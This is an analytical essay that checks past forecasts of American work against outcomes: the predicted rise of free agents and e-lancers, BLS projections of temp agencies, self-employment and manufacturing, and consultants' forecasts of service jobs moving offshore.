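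| Malone and Laubacher | 2000 | Contractors, part-time and temporary employees | Over a quarter of workers |
| Pink, to Salon | 2001 | Soloists, temps and microbusiness owners | About 30 million |
| Wenger | 2001 | Everyone without a regular full-time job, including part-timers | 26.6 percent of workers |
| Freelancers Union and Upwork, cited by the Economic Policy Institute | 2014 | Anyone with side, temporary or project work in the past year | 53 million |

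### Why firms were supposed to dissolve

To explain why the number of free agents should grow, the forecasters relied on an old argument by the economist Ronald Coase, which the blog post *The e-lance economy* (2008) summarizes. Buying work on the open market costs more than the price of the work, because the buyer also has to find someone who can do it, explain what is needed and agree on terms. Firms exist because for many tasks it is cheaper to employ people and tell them what to do.

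Malone and Laubacher argued that when the internet makes it easy to find people and exchange information, a company loses much of its reason to keep staff between projects. It can instead hire "e-lancers", their word for electronically connected freelancers, for a single job, and the group breaks up when the job is done.

Malone had described the end state some years earlier, at an MIT roundtable on how people would work in 2020. Paul Strassmann, a former information systems executive, wrote an account of the meeting in 1995, which is now in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet. In Strassmann's paraphrase, Malone foresaw one-person firms working from home or from a hotel-like office. They would come together for a project the way directors, camera crews and actors do for a film, and they would sell their services in an electronic auction, where competition would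 take over the role of managers.

Pink also argued that a designer or consultant could buy the laptop she needed, whereas an industrial worker needed a factory. He thought workers had a motive to become free agents because the layoffs of the late 1980s and early 1990s had ended the old exchange of loyalty for security. Working for several clients, he argued, was therefore no riskier than working for one employer. His example was Risi, whose bank hesitated to give her a mortgage because she had no job. She replied that she could keep making payments if she lost one of her six clients, but not if she lost a job at Apple.

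The weak step in the argument is the inference that cheaper communication leads companies to have fewer employees. Suppose a company can have software written by an employee for $900 in wages plus $200 in management time, or by a freelancer for $900 plus $300 spent on finding and briefing him. It uses the employee. If better networks cut the cost of finding and briefing a freelancer to $100 and nothing else changes, the company switches, as the theory predicts. But the same networks also make it easier to manage staff. If the management cost falls to $50, the employee is still cheaper. The company's choice depends on how far each cost falls, and Coase's argument does not establish that.

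Malone's later work shows that the question was open. In a paper adapted from his book *The Future of Work*, Malone (2004) argued that cheap communication lets people "even in huge organizations" get the information they need to make their own decisions, so firms could keep the advantages of size and still offer the freedom of a small company. This forecast of looser management inside large firms follows from the same premise as the forecast that large firms would break up.

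In the passage that Elon University preserves, Strassmann doubted that most information specialists would be most useful as "freelance infomercenaries" who do an isolated task and leave. He argued that the important thing about a company's information systems is how the parts fit together, and that fitting them together takes knowledge of the company that people build up over years. A firm that bought all its systems work by auction would pay less for labor but lose that knowledge. He compared this to renting a home for 20 years and owning nothing at the end except receipts.

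In the software example, an employee who already knows the company's systems may finish the job in half the time, and no network gives a stranger that knowledge. The objection also implies that the theory should work for tasks a freelancer can do with little knowledge of the buyer and whose results the buyer can easily check. A later academic paper, *Transaction Cost Economics, Labor Law, and the Gig Economy*, divides the costs that technology has reduced into narrower categories, including the costs of trusting a stranger and of measuring his work. On this account, cheaper measurement makes it easier for a firm to contract work out instead of employing someone. An app can confirm that a meal arrived, but it is much harder to determine with software whether a new billing system will cause trouble in three years.

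Malone and Laubacher recognized that employment provides more than coordination. In their 2000 article, they asked who would supply health care, pensions, training and company to people who moved from job to job, and answered "guilds". They pointed to the Screen Actors Guild, where as much as 30 percent of members' base pay went into a benefits fund, and imagined associations whose members paid in during good years in return for a guaranteed minimum income in bad ones. They suggested that professional societies, unions or staffing firms might grow into this role. Their forecast therefore depended on new institutions as well as new technology.

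### Forecasts with dates, and RAND's forecast without a number

Neither Pink nor Malone and Laubacher said how many free agents there would be in a given year, but *A Look Ahead* (2000), a briefing that the Society for Human Resource Management wrote for personnel managers, collected several such forecasts. Ed Sarpolus, a Michigan pollster, expected 11 million more free agents by 2004 and thought they would make up nearly half the workforce by about 2020. Richard Worzel, a Canadian futurist, expected self-employment to account for more than a third of all jobs by 2020. The briefing also quotes the Employment Policy Foundation as saying that the categories in the official data had not grown over time, and adds that there was little evidence of free agents finding contracts through online postings.

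Pink was more careful than some of the people who cited him. He rejected predictions that half of Americans would be self-employed by 2005, and he told Salon that traditional jobs were "not going away". On C-SPAN he said he expected people to hold "dual passports" and move back and forth between corporate jobs and independence. A yearly count of independent workers is a poor test of this forecast about careers, because the total can stay flat while many people move in both directions.

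The most sober forecast was a 2004 RAND study for the Labor Department by Lynn Karoly and Constantijn Panis. They expected a shift over the next 10 to 15 years from permanent, lifetime jobs toward less permanent and even nonstandard relationships, such as self-employment, and arrangements such as distance work, but they did not estimate its size. Their list of causes resembled Malone's, and they thought e-lancers might make up some sectors. They also considered that parents balancing jobs and families, older people and people with disabilities might want such work. According to the preface, their aim was "not so much to predict the future" as to understand the forces behind it.

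### The score

The share of Americans in nonstandard work was falling while these forecasts were being written. Wenger's figures, which include part-timers, show it falling from 29.4 percent in 1995 to 28.7 percent in 1997, 27.4 percent in 1999 and 26.6 percent in 2001. Between 1997 and 2001, the share in part-time work fell by 0.8 of a percentage point, the share who were self-employed but not contractors fell by 0.7, and the share who were self-employed contractors fell by 0.3, while only on-call work grew.

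Wenger attributes the decline to a strong economy, which let people move out of nonstandard work into regular full-time jobs. The boom that made free agency look like the future was, on the whole, moving workers away from it. Forecasters could have known this, since the society's May 2000 briefing, published a year before Pink's book, cites the fall from 29.4 to 28.7 percent.

Pink said on C-SPAN that women were becoming self-employed at 12 times the rate of men. If so, the share of women working for themselves should have risen quickly. In Wenger's tables, the share of working women who were contractors or otherwise self-employed fell from 8.8 percent in 1997 to 8.0 percent in 2001. Among men it fell from 13.5 to 12.4 percent.

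The self-employment rate did not rise after 2001 either. *Self-Employment as a Contributor to Job Growth* (Levine 2004) put the self-employed at about 7 percent of nonfarm jobs over the previous few decades. The broader official count that the Economic Policy Institute used was 14.8 million in 2014, compared with the 14 million that Pink had started from in 1997, and total employment grew proportionally more over that period. In the household supplement, the contractor share was 7.4 percent in 2023, one percentage point higher than in 2001.

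Sarpolus's forecast for 2004 can be checked against figures from February 2005. The four alternative arrangements covered 12.2 million people in 1999 and roughly 15 million by then, an increase of about 3 million, compared with the 11 million he had expected. His forecast for 2020 missed by more. Even the Gallup survey's 14.8 percent is less than a third of the 50 percent he had forecast.

RAND reviewed its own forecast in *Evolving 21st-Century Workplace and the American Workforce* (2016). Karoly and her colleague Krishna Kumar wrote that the 2004 study had predicted less standardized employment and that recent research bore this out, with the share of workers in alternative arrangements growing from 10 to 16 percent in a decade. The 16 percent was Katz and Krueger's figure for 2015, and they later corrected the rise to one or two percentage points. Karoly and Kumar could not have known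 that in 2016, but either rise would have fitted the forecast, which did not say how large the change would be.

The same article contains evidence against the other half of the forecast. Job tenure, the time people have spent with their current employer, had been stable or rising over the previous decade. If temporary jobs had been replacing permanent ones, average tenure should have fallen. An aging workforce also raises tenure, since older people have had more time to stay with one employer, so the trend does not prove that jobs became more secure. The official share of workers in contingent jobs also fell slightly between 2005 and 2017.

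RAND was right about distance work, though most of the change came with the pandemic in 2020, just after its 15-year forecast period ended. Companies used cheap communication to let people work from home but kept most of them as employees, one of the two outcomes that Malone's premise allowed.

Pink defended the forecast in a 2012 post on his website, writing that the recession, broadband, smartphones and the erosion of job security had "reinforced the underlying trends". The same year, he said in *Dan Pink Interview* (Greengard, 2012) that companies now had to treat their own staff more like outside talent, and that ordinary employment had become a lot more like free agency. Some of this is plausible. Firms did shift retirement risk onto workers, for example, by replacing fixed-benefit pensions with savings accounts. But this changes the claim, because the book's subtitle was about new independent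 workers transforming the way Americans live, and employees with weaker pensions are not independent workers.

*The Free-Agent Nation at Twenty* (2021), a newsletter essay by a writer who had built a gig marketplace at Xerox after reading Pink, defends the forecast more directly. It argues that the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not track free agents meaningfully in 2001 and still does not, confusing them with contractors or small businesses. It also lists what has appeared since: online marketplaces for gigs, coworking spaces, electronic payment, videoconferencing, and cloud software for every business task. The list is accurate, and Pink predicted much of it. But although the conditions that were supposed to produce a free-agent workforce arrived more fully than anyone in 2001 had described, the share of people who worked as free agents hardly moved. Poor measurement is not an adequate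 defense, because the forms that firms file with the IRS show the same flat trend outside the platforms.

### Side earnings through platforms

In the tax data that Garin and his colleagues assembled, the number of people working through apps nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023, to more than 5.5 million, while other contract work shrank and contract workers' total share of the workforce barely changed.

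These workers resemble the e-lancer in some ways. A network connects them to buyers, software assigns the jobs, and nobody promises them work tomorrow. Malone's electronic auction market also exists in the form of Upwork, which grew out of a merger of two early freelance sites, Elance and oDesk. But a ride-hailing driver does not build up a portfolio of clients as Risi did. On most rides the platform sets the fare, and the customer never needs to see the driver again. Before the pandemic, most platform workers also had a wage job, which provided most of their income and often their health insurance.

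Malone and Laubacher expected companies to replace employees with teams of specialists hired for projects. Platforms instead grew mainly by selling rides and deliveries to households, which had never employed drivers. These tasks are short and need no knowledge of the customer, and a phone can check that the driver has finished. Strassmann's objection does not rule out freelancers for these tasks, but they are very different from the systems work he and Malone were arguing about.

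Pink's idea of "dual passports" comes closest to describing platform work. He imagined people leaving a corporation for some years and then returning, with the experience counting in their favor. Most platform workers instead do both kinds of work at once, teaching or stocking shelves during the week and driving on Saturday. A forecaster who counted only main jobs would have missed them, and one who counted everyone with any independent income would have mistaken them for people leaving their employers.

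### The same internet in Britain and the Netherlands

If cheap networks were enough to dissolve firms, self-employment should have grown wherever people had them. Britain and the Netherlands had much the same internet as the United States, and the number of people working alone in those two countries rose for years. Britain's Labour Force Survey counted about 3.3 million self-employed people in 2001, or 12 percent of workers, and about 4.8 million in 2017, or 15 percent. Nearly all of the increase was in people without employees. In the Netherlands, the solo self-employed rose from roughly 8 percent of workers in the early 2000s to about 12 percent by the late 2010s. Pink's forecast would have held up fairly well in either country, at least on the direction of change.

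The three countries differed more in their rules than in their technology. In 2019 a British employee paid 12 percent of most earnings in National Insurance, the payroll tax, and the employer added 13.8 percent. A self-employed person doing the same work paid 9 percent, and the client paid none. The Dutch government let self-employed people who worked enough hours deduct €7,280 a year from taxable profit, and did not require them to buy disability insurance. An American contractor pays 15.3 percent in Social Security and Medicare taxes, the same as an employee and employer pay together, so relabeling an employee as a contractor does not reduce that tax. The American firm can still save on benefits and overtime, but the worker has less to gain than a British or Dutch worker.

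Health insurance is the other obvious American difference. Pink told Salon that the country had a health care system designed for employees. The editor Patricia Panchak objected in *Free-Agent Foofaraw*, her review of his book for the trade magazine IndustryWeek, that many capable people wanted a paycheck and the insurance that came with it. Reliance on employers for insurance may have held the numbers down, but it can't be the whole explanation. The contractor share in the 2017 supplement was half a point lower than in 2005, even though the Affordable Care Act had let people without an employer buy subsidized coverage since 2014.

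Britain after 2019 is a harder test, because remote work became easier and more common than ever while the number of self-employed people fell from about 5 million to about 4.3 million by 2021. The pandemic destroyed some self-employed people's businesses. Others became employees on paper while doing the same work, at a time when the government was paying most of the wages of furloughed employees. In April 2021 the government also made larger private companies responsible for deciding whether contractors who worked through their own companies were really employees, and liable for the tax on wrong decisions.

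The Dutch government changed its rules in the same direction. It had largely suspended enforcement against false self-employment in 2016, after a new law left clients unsure which contractors they could safely hire. It then gradually cut the tax deduction for self-employed people, to €2,470 in 2025, and the tax authority resumed enforcement in January of that year. A company that kept the same programmer as a contractor now risked a bill for unpaid payroll taxes, even though the technology the programmer used had not changed.

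The British gap in payroll taxes existed well before 2001, so it cannot by itself explain why the rise happened when it did, and cheaper communication may have helped people take advantage of it. The comparison still counts against the simple theory that falling communication costs move people out of employment whatever the law is. To forecast the number of American free agents, Pink or Malone would have had to predict how Congress, the IRS and the courts would treat them.

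## Official projections of temporary help and self-employment

In the early 2000s, BLS economists projected that self-employment would hardly grow and that temp agencies would add more jobs than any other industry. Their self-employment projection was close, but temp agencies employed fewer people in 2010 than in 2000. In June 2026, temps held about 1.6 percent of payroll jobs, down from 2.0 percent in 2000.

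The Bureau of Labor Statistics began describing job prospects soon after the Second World War to give returning veterans career information, and it published its first numerical projections in 1960. Its economists start with the whole economy and work down to individual occupations, so an error in an early step affects the later ones.

### From population to occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first projects the size of the labor force by multiplying the projected population of each age, sex and race group by the share it expects to be working or looking for work. In the 2000–10 round, BLS projected a labor force of 157.7 million for 2010, up from 140.9 million, and expected women's participation to rise in nearly every age group.

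BLS then estimates how much those workers will produce. The model requires an unemployment rate for the final year, and because BLS does not forecast recessions, it assumes an economy near full employment. For 2010 it used 4 percent, the actual rate in 2000. Berman (2001) projected in *Industry output and employment projections to 2010* that industry output would grow 3.3 percent a year, about as fast as in the 1990s.

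Next, BLS divides total output among the goods and services that households, governments, investing firms and foreign customers buy, and calculates how much every industry must produce to supply them, including what industries sell to one another. Suppose customers buy $100 billion worth of cars. For each dollar of sales, carmakers spend 20 cents on steel and 1 cent on temps, and steelmakers spend 2 cents on temps. Carmakers then buy $1 billion of temp services, and steelmakers, with sales of $20 billion, buy another $0.4 billion. In matrix form, x = Ax + f, where x is the output of each industry, f is what final customers buy, and A contains what each industry buys from every other per dollar of its own output. BLS estimates A and f for the future year and solves for x.

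BLS projects each industry's jobs by dividing the industry's output by the output it expects per worker. In 2002 temp agencies and related firms produced about $32,000 per job, so the $1.4 billion in the example would support about 44,000 jobs. If carmakers raised their spending on temps from 1 cent to 1.5 cents per dollar, the number would rise to about 59,000 even if car sales stayed the same. Temp agencies sell almost entirely to other businesses, so a projection of temp jobs depends heavily on how much BLS expects those businesses to use temps.

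Finally, BLS splits each industry's jobs among occupations, starting from the current mix and adjusting it for expected changes. In *Occupational employment projections to 2010*, Hecker (2001) expected office jobs to grow more slowly than total employment in almost every industry because of automation and firms' greater use of temps, who count as agency employees. Part of the projected growth in temp jobs was therefore a transfer of existing jobs.

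BLS handles the self-employed separately because they are not on anyone's payroll. It takes their number from the household survey and projects it by carrying forward past ratios of self-employed people to all workers. People who have incorporated their business count as employees of their own company. Hecker, for example, expected fewer self-employed physicians and dentists mainly because they were moving into incorporated group practices.

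### The numbers for 2010 and 2012

In the 2000–10 round, BLS expected personnel supply, the industry that includes temp agencies, to grow from 3.9 million to 5.8 million jobs. Avasant ranked this projected gain first, but it was the largest only among narrowly defined industries. BLS expected health services, which it splits into several industries, to add 2.8 million jobs in total, according to the Occupational Outlook Quarterly (2001).

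Hecker's projection that self-employment would rise from 11.5 to 11.7 million was the net result of large changes in opposite directions. He expected the number of farmers and ranchers, almost all of them self-employed, to fall by 328,000. He also expected fewer self-employed lawyers, because new practices were hard to establish. But he projected that self-employment would rise 51 percent in computer and mathematical occupations and almost 15 percent among managers and business professionals other than farmers. BLS therefore expected something like Pink's free agents in the fields Pink wrote about, but too few to change the total much.

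BLS replaced these numbers two years later. Berman (2004), in *Industry output and employment projections to 2012*, projected that employment services, the new name for roughly the same industry, would grow from 3.2 million jobs in 2002 to 5.0 million in 2012, the second-largest gain of any industry. He expected "flexible work arrangements and schedules" to keep spreading and professional employer organizations to grow. These firms take over a client's payroll, benefits and insurance paperwork and formally become an employer of its staff. The industry total includes those workers, although they are not temps.

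The industry lost more than 600,000 jobs between the two base years. BLS lowered its starting point but projected almost the same gain, 1.8 million jobs instead of 1.9 million.

The table compares this second round of projections with actual outcomes, in millions of jobs. The benchmark column adds the change from 1992 to 2002 to the 2002 number. This benchmark is cruder than the straight line BLS fits in its own evaluations, but anyone could have calculated it from Berman's tables.

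| | 2002 | BLS projection for 2012 | Same change as in 1992–2002 | Actual 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 144.0 | 165.3 | 164.7 | 145.4 |
| Employment services | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Manufacturing | 15.3 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Private health care and social assistance | 13.5 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Nonfarm self-employed and unpaid family workers | 9.02 | 9.16 | 9.03 | 8.8 |

The benchmark is closer in every row. But five rows from a single year are a small test, and 2012 favors any method that gives lower numbers, because the economy had not yet recovered from the recession of 2007–09. Ian Wyatt, a BLS economist, found that the bureau's projections for 1996–2006, a calmer decade, beat naive models, although they missed the housing bubble and the rise in oil prices.

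### Self-employment: close, with some luck

BLS projected 9.06 million nonfarm self-employed and unpaid family workers for 2010, and the household survey figure was 8.94 million. The ten-year projection was off by about 1 percent, far more accurate than the free-agent writers' forecasts.

BLS's accuracy about the group's size was partly luck. It expected the group to grow slowly while total employment grew fast, so that the group's share of all jobs would fall from 6.0 to 5.4 percent. Total employment did not grow, and the share was about 6.2 percent in 2010. In the second round, Berman projected a small rise between 2002 and 2012, but there was a small decline.

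The BLS projection probably came close because the number of self-employed people changes little from decade to decade. By Berman's figures, it rose by only 10,000 between 1992 and 2002, a period that included a long boom and a recession. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate as the BLS projection.

### Temp work: no boom

Personnel supply, by then renamed, had about 2.7 million jobs in 2010, less than half the projected 5.8 million. The decline had begun before the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the projection in late 2001, so the projection's base year was already out of date. The bureau's *Falling employment in personnel services* (2002) reported that jobs in business services, which included personnel supply, peaked in September 2000 and then fell more steeply than at any time in the 43 years on record. Personnel supply accounted for most of the drop.

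The staffing association's count of average daily employment shows a similar fall, from 2.54 million in 2000 to 2.06 million in 2002, according to the industry profile *Personnel Services*.

The payroll series for temp agencies, which excludes professional employer organizations and placement firms, covers the whole period. The figures below are yearly averages, except the last.

| | Temp agency jobs (millions) | Share of payroll jobs (percent) |
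|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2000 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2006 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 2009 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2012 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2019 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Temporary help's share of employment nearly doubled in the 1990s and has not risen above about 2 percent since. The household supplement shows lower shares, from 0.6 to 1.0 percent, but neither source shows growth after 2000.

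Firms use temps to adjust quickly, so temp jobs fall early in a recession and return early in a recovery. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, temp agencies added 205,000 jobs in 2004 (*Temporary help trends*, 2005) and 494,000 between September 2009 and November 2010. Reports of a temp boom tend to appear in such years. But the number of temp jobs in 2010 was still well below its 2000 level, so the rebound alone was not evidence of a lasting shift toward temporary work.

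The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had a reasonable basis for expecting growth. It reported at the time that personnel supply had added over 2 million jobs in the 1990s, more than any other industry, and it projected a similar gain of 1.9 million for the next decade. In its 2002–12 projections, the industry's output grew 5.1 percent a year, compared with 3.3 percent for all output. BLS therefore expected client firms to keep raising the share of their spending that went to agencies, as in the example of the carmakers. Instead, firms stopped raising it once temps made up about one in fifty payroll jobs.

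### The 2000 peak and the 4 percent assumption

BLS missed total employment by much more than it missed temp work. It projected 167.8 million jobs for 2010, but the economy had 143.1 million, 2.5 million fewer than in 2000. The usual explanation is that BLS started from a boom year and assumed unemployment would be the same 4 percent in 2010, when it was actually 9.6 percent, but this explains only part of the error.

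A projected labor force of 157.7 million with 4 percent unemployment means 151.4 million people at work. Actual employment in 2010 was 139.1 million, or 12.3 million lower. Higher unemployment accounts for about 8.6 million of the shortfall, and a smaller labor force than projected accounts for the other 3.7 million.

Half of the total error of 24.7 million jobs remains to be explained, however. It comes from the difference between the number of jobs and the number of people at work. BLS adds payroll jobs, which count a person with two employers twice, to household data on the self-employed. In 2000 its tables showed about 10 million more jobs than people at work. It projected a gap of about 16 million for 2010, but the actual gap was 4 million. BLS had treated a discrepancy between two surveys as a trend. Some of the gap in 2000 was an error in the household survey, and BLS later raised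 its estimate of employment for that year by more than 1.5 million after the 2000 census found more people than expected.

The business cycle also cannot explain why there were fewer temps than projected. In 2019 unemployment was 3.7 percent, lower than BLS had assumed for 2010, and employers complained of a shortage of workers. Yet temps held only 1.9 percent of payroll jobs, slightly less than in 2000. If the recession were the only reason the projection failed, that share should have been well above its 2000 level by 2019.

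A projection for a boom year can instead be too low. In the round that began in 1988, BLS projected 136.2 million jobs for 2000, but its later count was 145.6 million because the decade ended in an unusually strong boom. In both cases the method gave a steady path, and the size of the error depended heavily on the state of the economy in the year used for comparison.

### Manufacturing

BLS's largest error for a single industry was in manufacturing. In 2001 it projected that factory employment would rise by 577,000 over the decade to 19.0 million, back to its 1990 level. Actual employment in 2010 was 11.5 million. A change in industry codes, which moved about 1.2 million jobs out of manufacturing, explains only a small part of the difference.

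In 2004, Berman reported that manufacturing had lost 1.5 million jobs between 1992 and 2002, about three-quarters of them in the 2001 recession. This suggested that the loss was temporary, and he projected a further decline of just 158,000 jobs by 2012. Manufacturing actually lost 3.4 million jobs over that period.

The projection depended on BLS's assumption that manufacturing output would grow by 3.4 percent a year, up from 2.3 percent in the previous decade. BLS also expected output per job to rise by 41 percent over ten years, which would have let factories produce much more with nearly the same number of workers. Had BLS kept the old rate of output growth and changed nothing else, it would have projected about 13.6 million jobs for 2012, which is still too many but removes almost half of the error. Factories lost so many jobs for reasons that included competition from China, and the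 projection did not allow for a shock of that size.

An error in the projection for one industry spreads to the industries that industry buys from. Factories are among the largest customers of temp agencies, so when BLS overestimated factory output, it also overestimated temp employment.

### Does the outlook beat a trend line?

BLS publishes its projections for individual occupations in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, which many students and career advisers use. Whether an occupation is projected to grow or shrink, and how it ranks against others, matters more to them than the total number of jobs.

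BLS's 2000–10 projections showed growth in all ten major occupational groups, but seven of them had fewer jobs in 2010 than in 2000. Production jobs, for example, were projected to grow by 6 percent but fell by about a third. The projected ranking of the groups was more accurate. BLS expected professional and service occupations to grow fastest, and both grew. Production and farming, two of the three groups it expected to grow slowest, had the largest percentage declines.

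The economist Maxim Massenkoff tested the Handbook over a much longer period in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* He appeared on a 2026 episode of the podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, *Which jobs are future-proofed?*, which gave the main results. The Handbook correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or shrink about 70 percent of the time. The third of occupations with the highest projected growth grew by 57 percent over two decades, and the third with the lowest grew by 12 percent.

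The 70 percent is less impressive than it sounds because employment usually rises over a decade or two, so predicting growth for every occupation would often be right. The difference between 57 and 12 percent is better evidence of forecasting skill, since it shows that the Handbook's ratings distinguished fast-growing occupations from slow-growing ones. The lowest-rated occupations still grew on average, so a poor outlook has usually meant slow growth rather than disappearance.

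Massenkoff's test also compared the official forecasts with a ranking of occupations by how fast they had been growing. According to *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report for the AI company Anthropic, the official forecasts had the direction right but "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends."

This fits the pattern in the 2002–12 table, where assuming the previous decade's change would repeat did at least as well as the official method. The official projections are still useful because BLS needs numbers that add up across industries and occupations, which separate trend lines for 700 occupations would not do. Where a trend broke, as it did for temp agencies after 2000, the trend line and the official projection both missed by about the same amount.

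## Consultants' forecasts of service jobs moved abroad

Forrester Research forecast that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Unlike BLS economists, who could check their projections against decades of job counts, the consultants who forecast offshoring had no counts of the jobs that moved. Nobody has produced any since, so no one can say exactly how accurate the forecast was. Judging by staff numbers in India and the Philippines, it seems to have been of the right order of magnitude, though probably too high. The drop in American employment that many readers took it to predict did not happen.

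### How Forrester got to 3.3 million

John McCarthy, a research director at Forrester, published the forecast in November 2002. According to GAO, he started with employment figures for 18 groups of service occupations and ranked each occupation on four factors related to offshoring. He then assumed that a growing share of jobs would be abroad by 2005, 2010 and 2015, with larger shares for higher-ranked occupations.

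Forrester's 2004 update of the forecast listed its criteria for rating a job: whether the work required knowledge or consisted of transactions, how much of it software already handled, whether workers abroad had the skills, and how much foreign suppliers would have to invest in training. Each of the four rankings had its own growth curve.

The forecast is a sum over occupations, J(t) = Σ Eᵢ × sᵣ(t), where Eᵢ is the number of jobs in occupation i and sᵣ(t) is the share of jobs that Forrester expected to have moved abroad by year t in occupations with rank r. If there are 2 million bookkeeping clerks, and their rank implies that 1 percent of the jobs leave by 2005 and 8 percent by 2015, the forecast includes 20,000 clerks for 2005 and 160,000 for 2015. The original version kept employment at its 2000 level, so the 2015 figure would still be 160,000 even if software had eliminated half of the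 bookkeeping jobs by then.

The job counts came from a federal survey of about 400,000 employers a year and were of much higher quality than the shares, which were judgments Forrester's analysts formed from company surveys, supplier briefings and four trips to India. In one survey of 139 companies, 58 percent sent no work abroad and had no plans to, while 6 percent sent work abroad wherever possible (Miller, 2004, *Offshoring is taking off, Forrester reports*). Forrester estimated that 5 percent of the 1,000 largest American companies were full users of offshoring, and said the process takes a firm two to five years. The growth curves therefore depended on how many of the other companies would follow, and how soon.

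Miller and Management Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating* reported Forrester's 2004 breakdown by occupation. The table uses it to calculate approximate shares, dividing Forrester's numbers for 2015 by the official job counts for 2002 in GAO's report. Forrester's groups may not match the official ones exactly.

| Occupations | US jobs, 2002 (millions) | Forrester: moved by 2015 | Implied share (percent) |
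|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 2.8 | 542,000 | 20 |
| Legal | 0.9 | Nearly 80,000 | 8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.4 | Close to 200,000 | 8 |
| Office and administrative support | 22.8 | 1.6 million | 7 |
| Management, business and financial | 11.9 | 618,000 | 5 |
| Life, physical and social science | 1.1 | 39,000 | 4 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.5 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Sales | 13.3 | 218,000 | 2 |
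| All of these | 56.7 | 3.4 million | 6 |

Almost half of the jobs in the forecast were office jobs, although the public debate focused on programmers. Forrester estimated that 146,000 office jobs, or 0.6 percent of the group, had moved abroad by 2003, and expected the number to grow elevenfold in twelve years. Each percentage point of office jobs expected to move added about 228,000 jobs to the forecast, so predicting 4 percent instead of 7 would have cut the total by nearly 700,000.

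Forrester's announcements gave one number for each year and no range. Early in 2003 McCarthy forecast that 472,632 computer jobs would move abroad, a figure Vaas (2003) repeated to worried programmers in *Offshore Outsourcing*. The last digits probably came from multiplying an exact job count by a rounded guess.

### The revision of 2004

In 2002 McCarthy expected a wave of jobs to move abroad over the next 16 months, then a two-year lull while executives assessed the results, then faster movement from 2005 to 2015. Humberto Andrade, a consultant whom Datamation interviewed about the forecast, doubted there would be a lull. He said many companies had been sending out small batches of work for years and already knew what it cost.

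Eighteen months later Forrester came to much the same view of the near term and raised its forecast for the end of 2005 from 588,000 jobs to 830,000. It raised its 2015 forecast by only 100,000, which it attributed to newer federal job counts. The new forecast still included a slow period, but it came later. Forrester's cumulative totals implied that 290,000 jobs would move abroad in 2005, about 120,000 a year from 2006 to 2008, and about 340,000 a year after 2010.

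Forrester gave several reasons for the faster start, including new services from Indian suppliers, the expansion of IBM and Accenture in India, and publicity. McCarthy told the Associated Press (*Flight of jobs abroad on rise*, 2004) that people "were reading about offshoring at their breakfast table", which led technology managers to consider it. His colleague Stephanie Moore told IT World Canada that the political fight had made more companies aware of the savings. Forrester's forecast had done much to start that fight, so it may have helped cause some of the offshoring it predicted.

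The revision was not an independent test, however, because Forrester's estimate that 315,000 jobs had moved by the end of 2003 came from the same analysts and the same kinds of interviews as the forecast. More than nine-tenths of the 3.4 million forecast moves were still in the future.

### Gartner, Deloitte and McKinsey

Reuters' *Report Looks at Tech Job Losses* (2003) reports that Gartner, a larger technology research firm, expected one in ten jobs at American computer services and software companies, and one in twenty technology jobs at other companies, to move abroad within 18 months, by the end of 2004. GAO reports the total as 500,000 jobs and notes that Gartner drew on talks with suppliers and buyers.

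Gartner's percentages applied to a very broad definition of the technology workforce, which the trade group ITAA estimated at 10.3 million people. The official count of computer and mathematical jobs was 2.8 million. Half a million jobs is 5 percent of ITAA's estimate but 18 percent of the official count. Forrester, using the official counts, expected only 181,000 computer jobs to have moved abroad by the end of 2005.

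In 2004 Gartner's Diane Morello estimated that 5 percent or less of American technology jobs were already abroad, at or below the low end of the earlier forecast. Datamation reported that she expected the share to reach 25 percent by 2010, though some of these would be new jobs in foreign offices rather than jobs taken from Americans. John Challenger, who ran a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, called the prediction alarmist because he expected small and medium-sized businesses to create too many technology jobs at home for the share to rise that high.

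Whether 25 percent was possible depends on which total it is a share of. A quarter of 2.8 million is 700,000, which is conceivable, but a quarter of 10.3 million is 2.6 million, more than the roughly 2.3 million people who worked in India's entire software and call-center industry in 2010, serving customers all over the world.

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 27 of the world's largest financial institutions and predicted that financial companies in North America, Europe and Asia would move 2 million of their 13 million jobs abroad by 2008, according to Datamation's *Deloitte says 2 million jobs moving offshore*. Thirty percent of the surveyed firms had operations abroad at the time, and 75 percent expected to within two years. The forecast included 850,000 American jobs. GAO found that Deloitte estimated the number of American financial workers by scaling up from the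 size of the industry in Germany.

Deloitte's figure is hard to reconcile with the other forecasts. Forrester expected only 1.2 million American jobs across all service occupations to have moved abroad by 2008. American finance and insurance companies employed about 5.9 million people in 2003 and about 6.0 million in 2008, although these totals do not show how many they would have employed without offshoring. Deloitte had assumed that companies would carry out all their plans on schedule.

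*The emerging global labor market*, a study by McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that 11 percent of the world's service jobs, or 161 million, could be done remotely. It estimates that 1.7 million of these jobs had moved offshore by 2003 and forecasts 4.1 million for 2008, about 1 percent of the service labor that developed countries needed. The study attributes most of the gap between potential and actual offshoring to obstacles inside companies, such as managers' attitudes and work that was hard to separate from the rest of the business.

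McKinsey's forecast implies that the number of service jobs moved abroad would rise by 2.4 million in five years, across all service industries and developed countries. Deloitte expected 2 million from finance alone, so at least one of the forecasts was probably far off. Deloitte's is the less likely of the two, because India's software and call-center industry had only about 2 million employees in 2008, and only some of them worked for foreign banks and insurers.

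### What the consultants had to sell

GAO's table of forecasts notes that Forrester, Gartner, Deloitte, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey each provide consulting services to companies. Public statements by three of the firms show why this matters. Woodie (2004) reported in *Gartner* that Gartner's chief executive had told a conference that companies wanting to survive should consider moving technology jobs abroad. When Forrester forecast that 1.2 million European jobs would move by 2015, it warned that "laggards" in Germany, France and Italy would lose competitiveness and might be taken over. CFO quoted the head of Deloitte's American outsourcing advisory practice as estimating that offshore jobs in finance had increased fivefold in a year.

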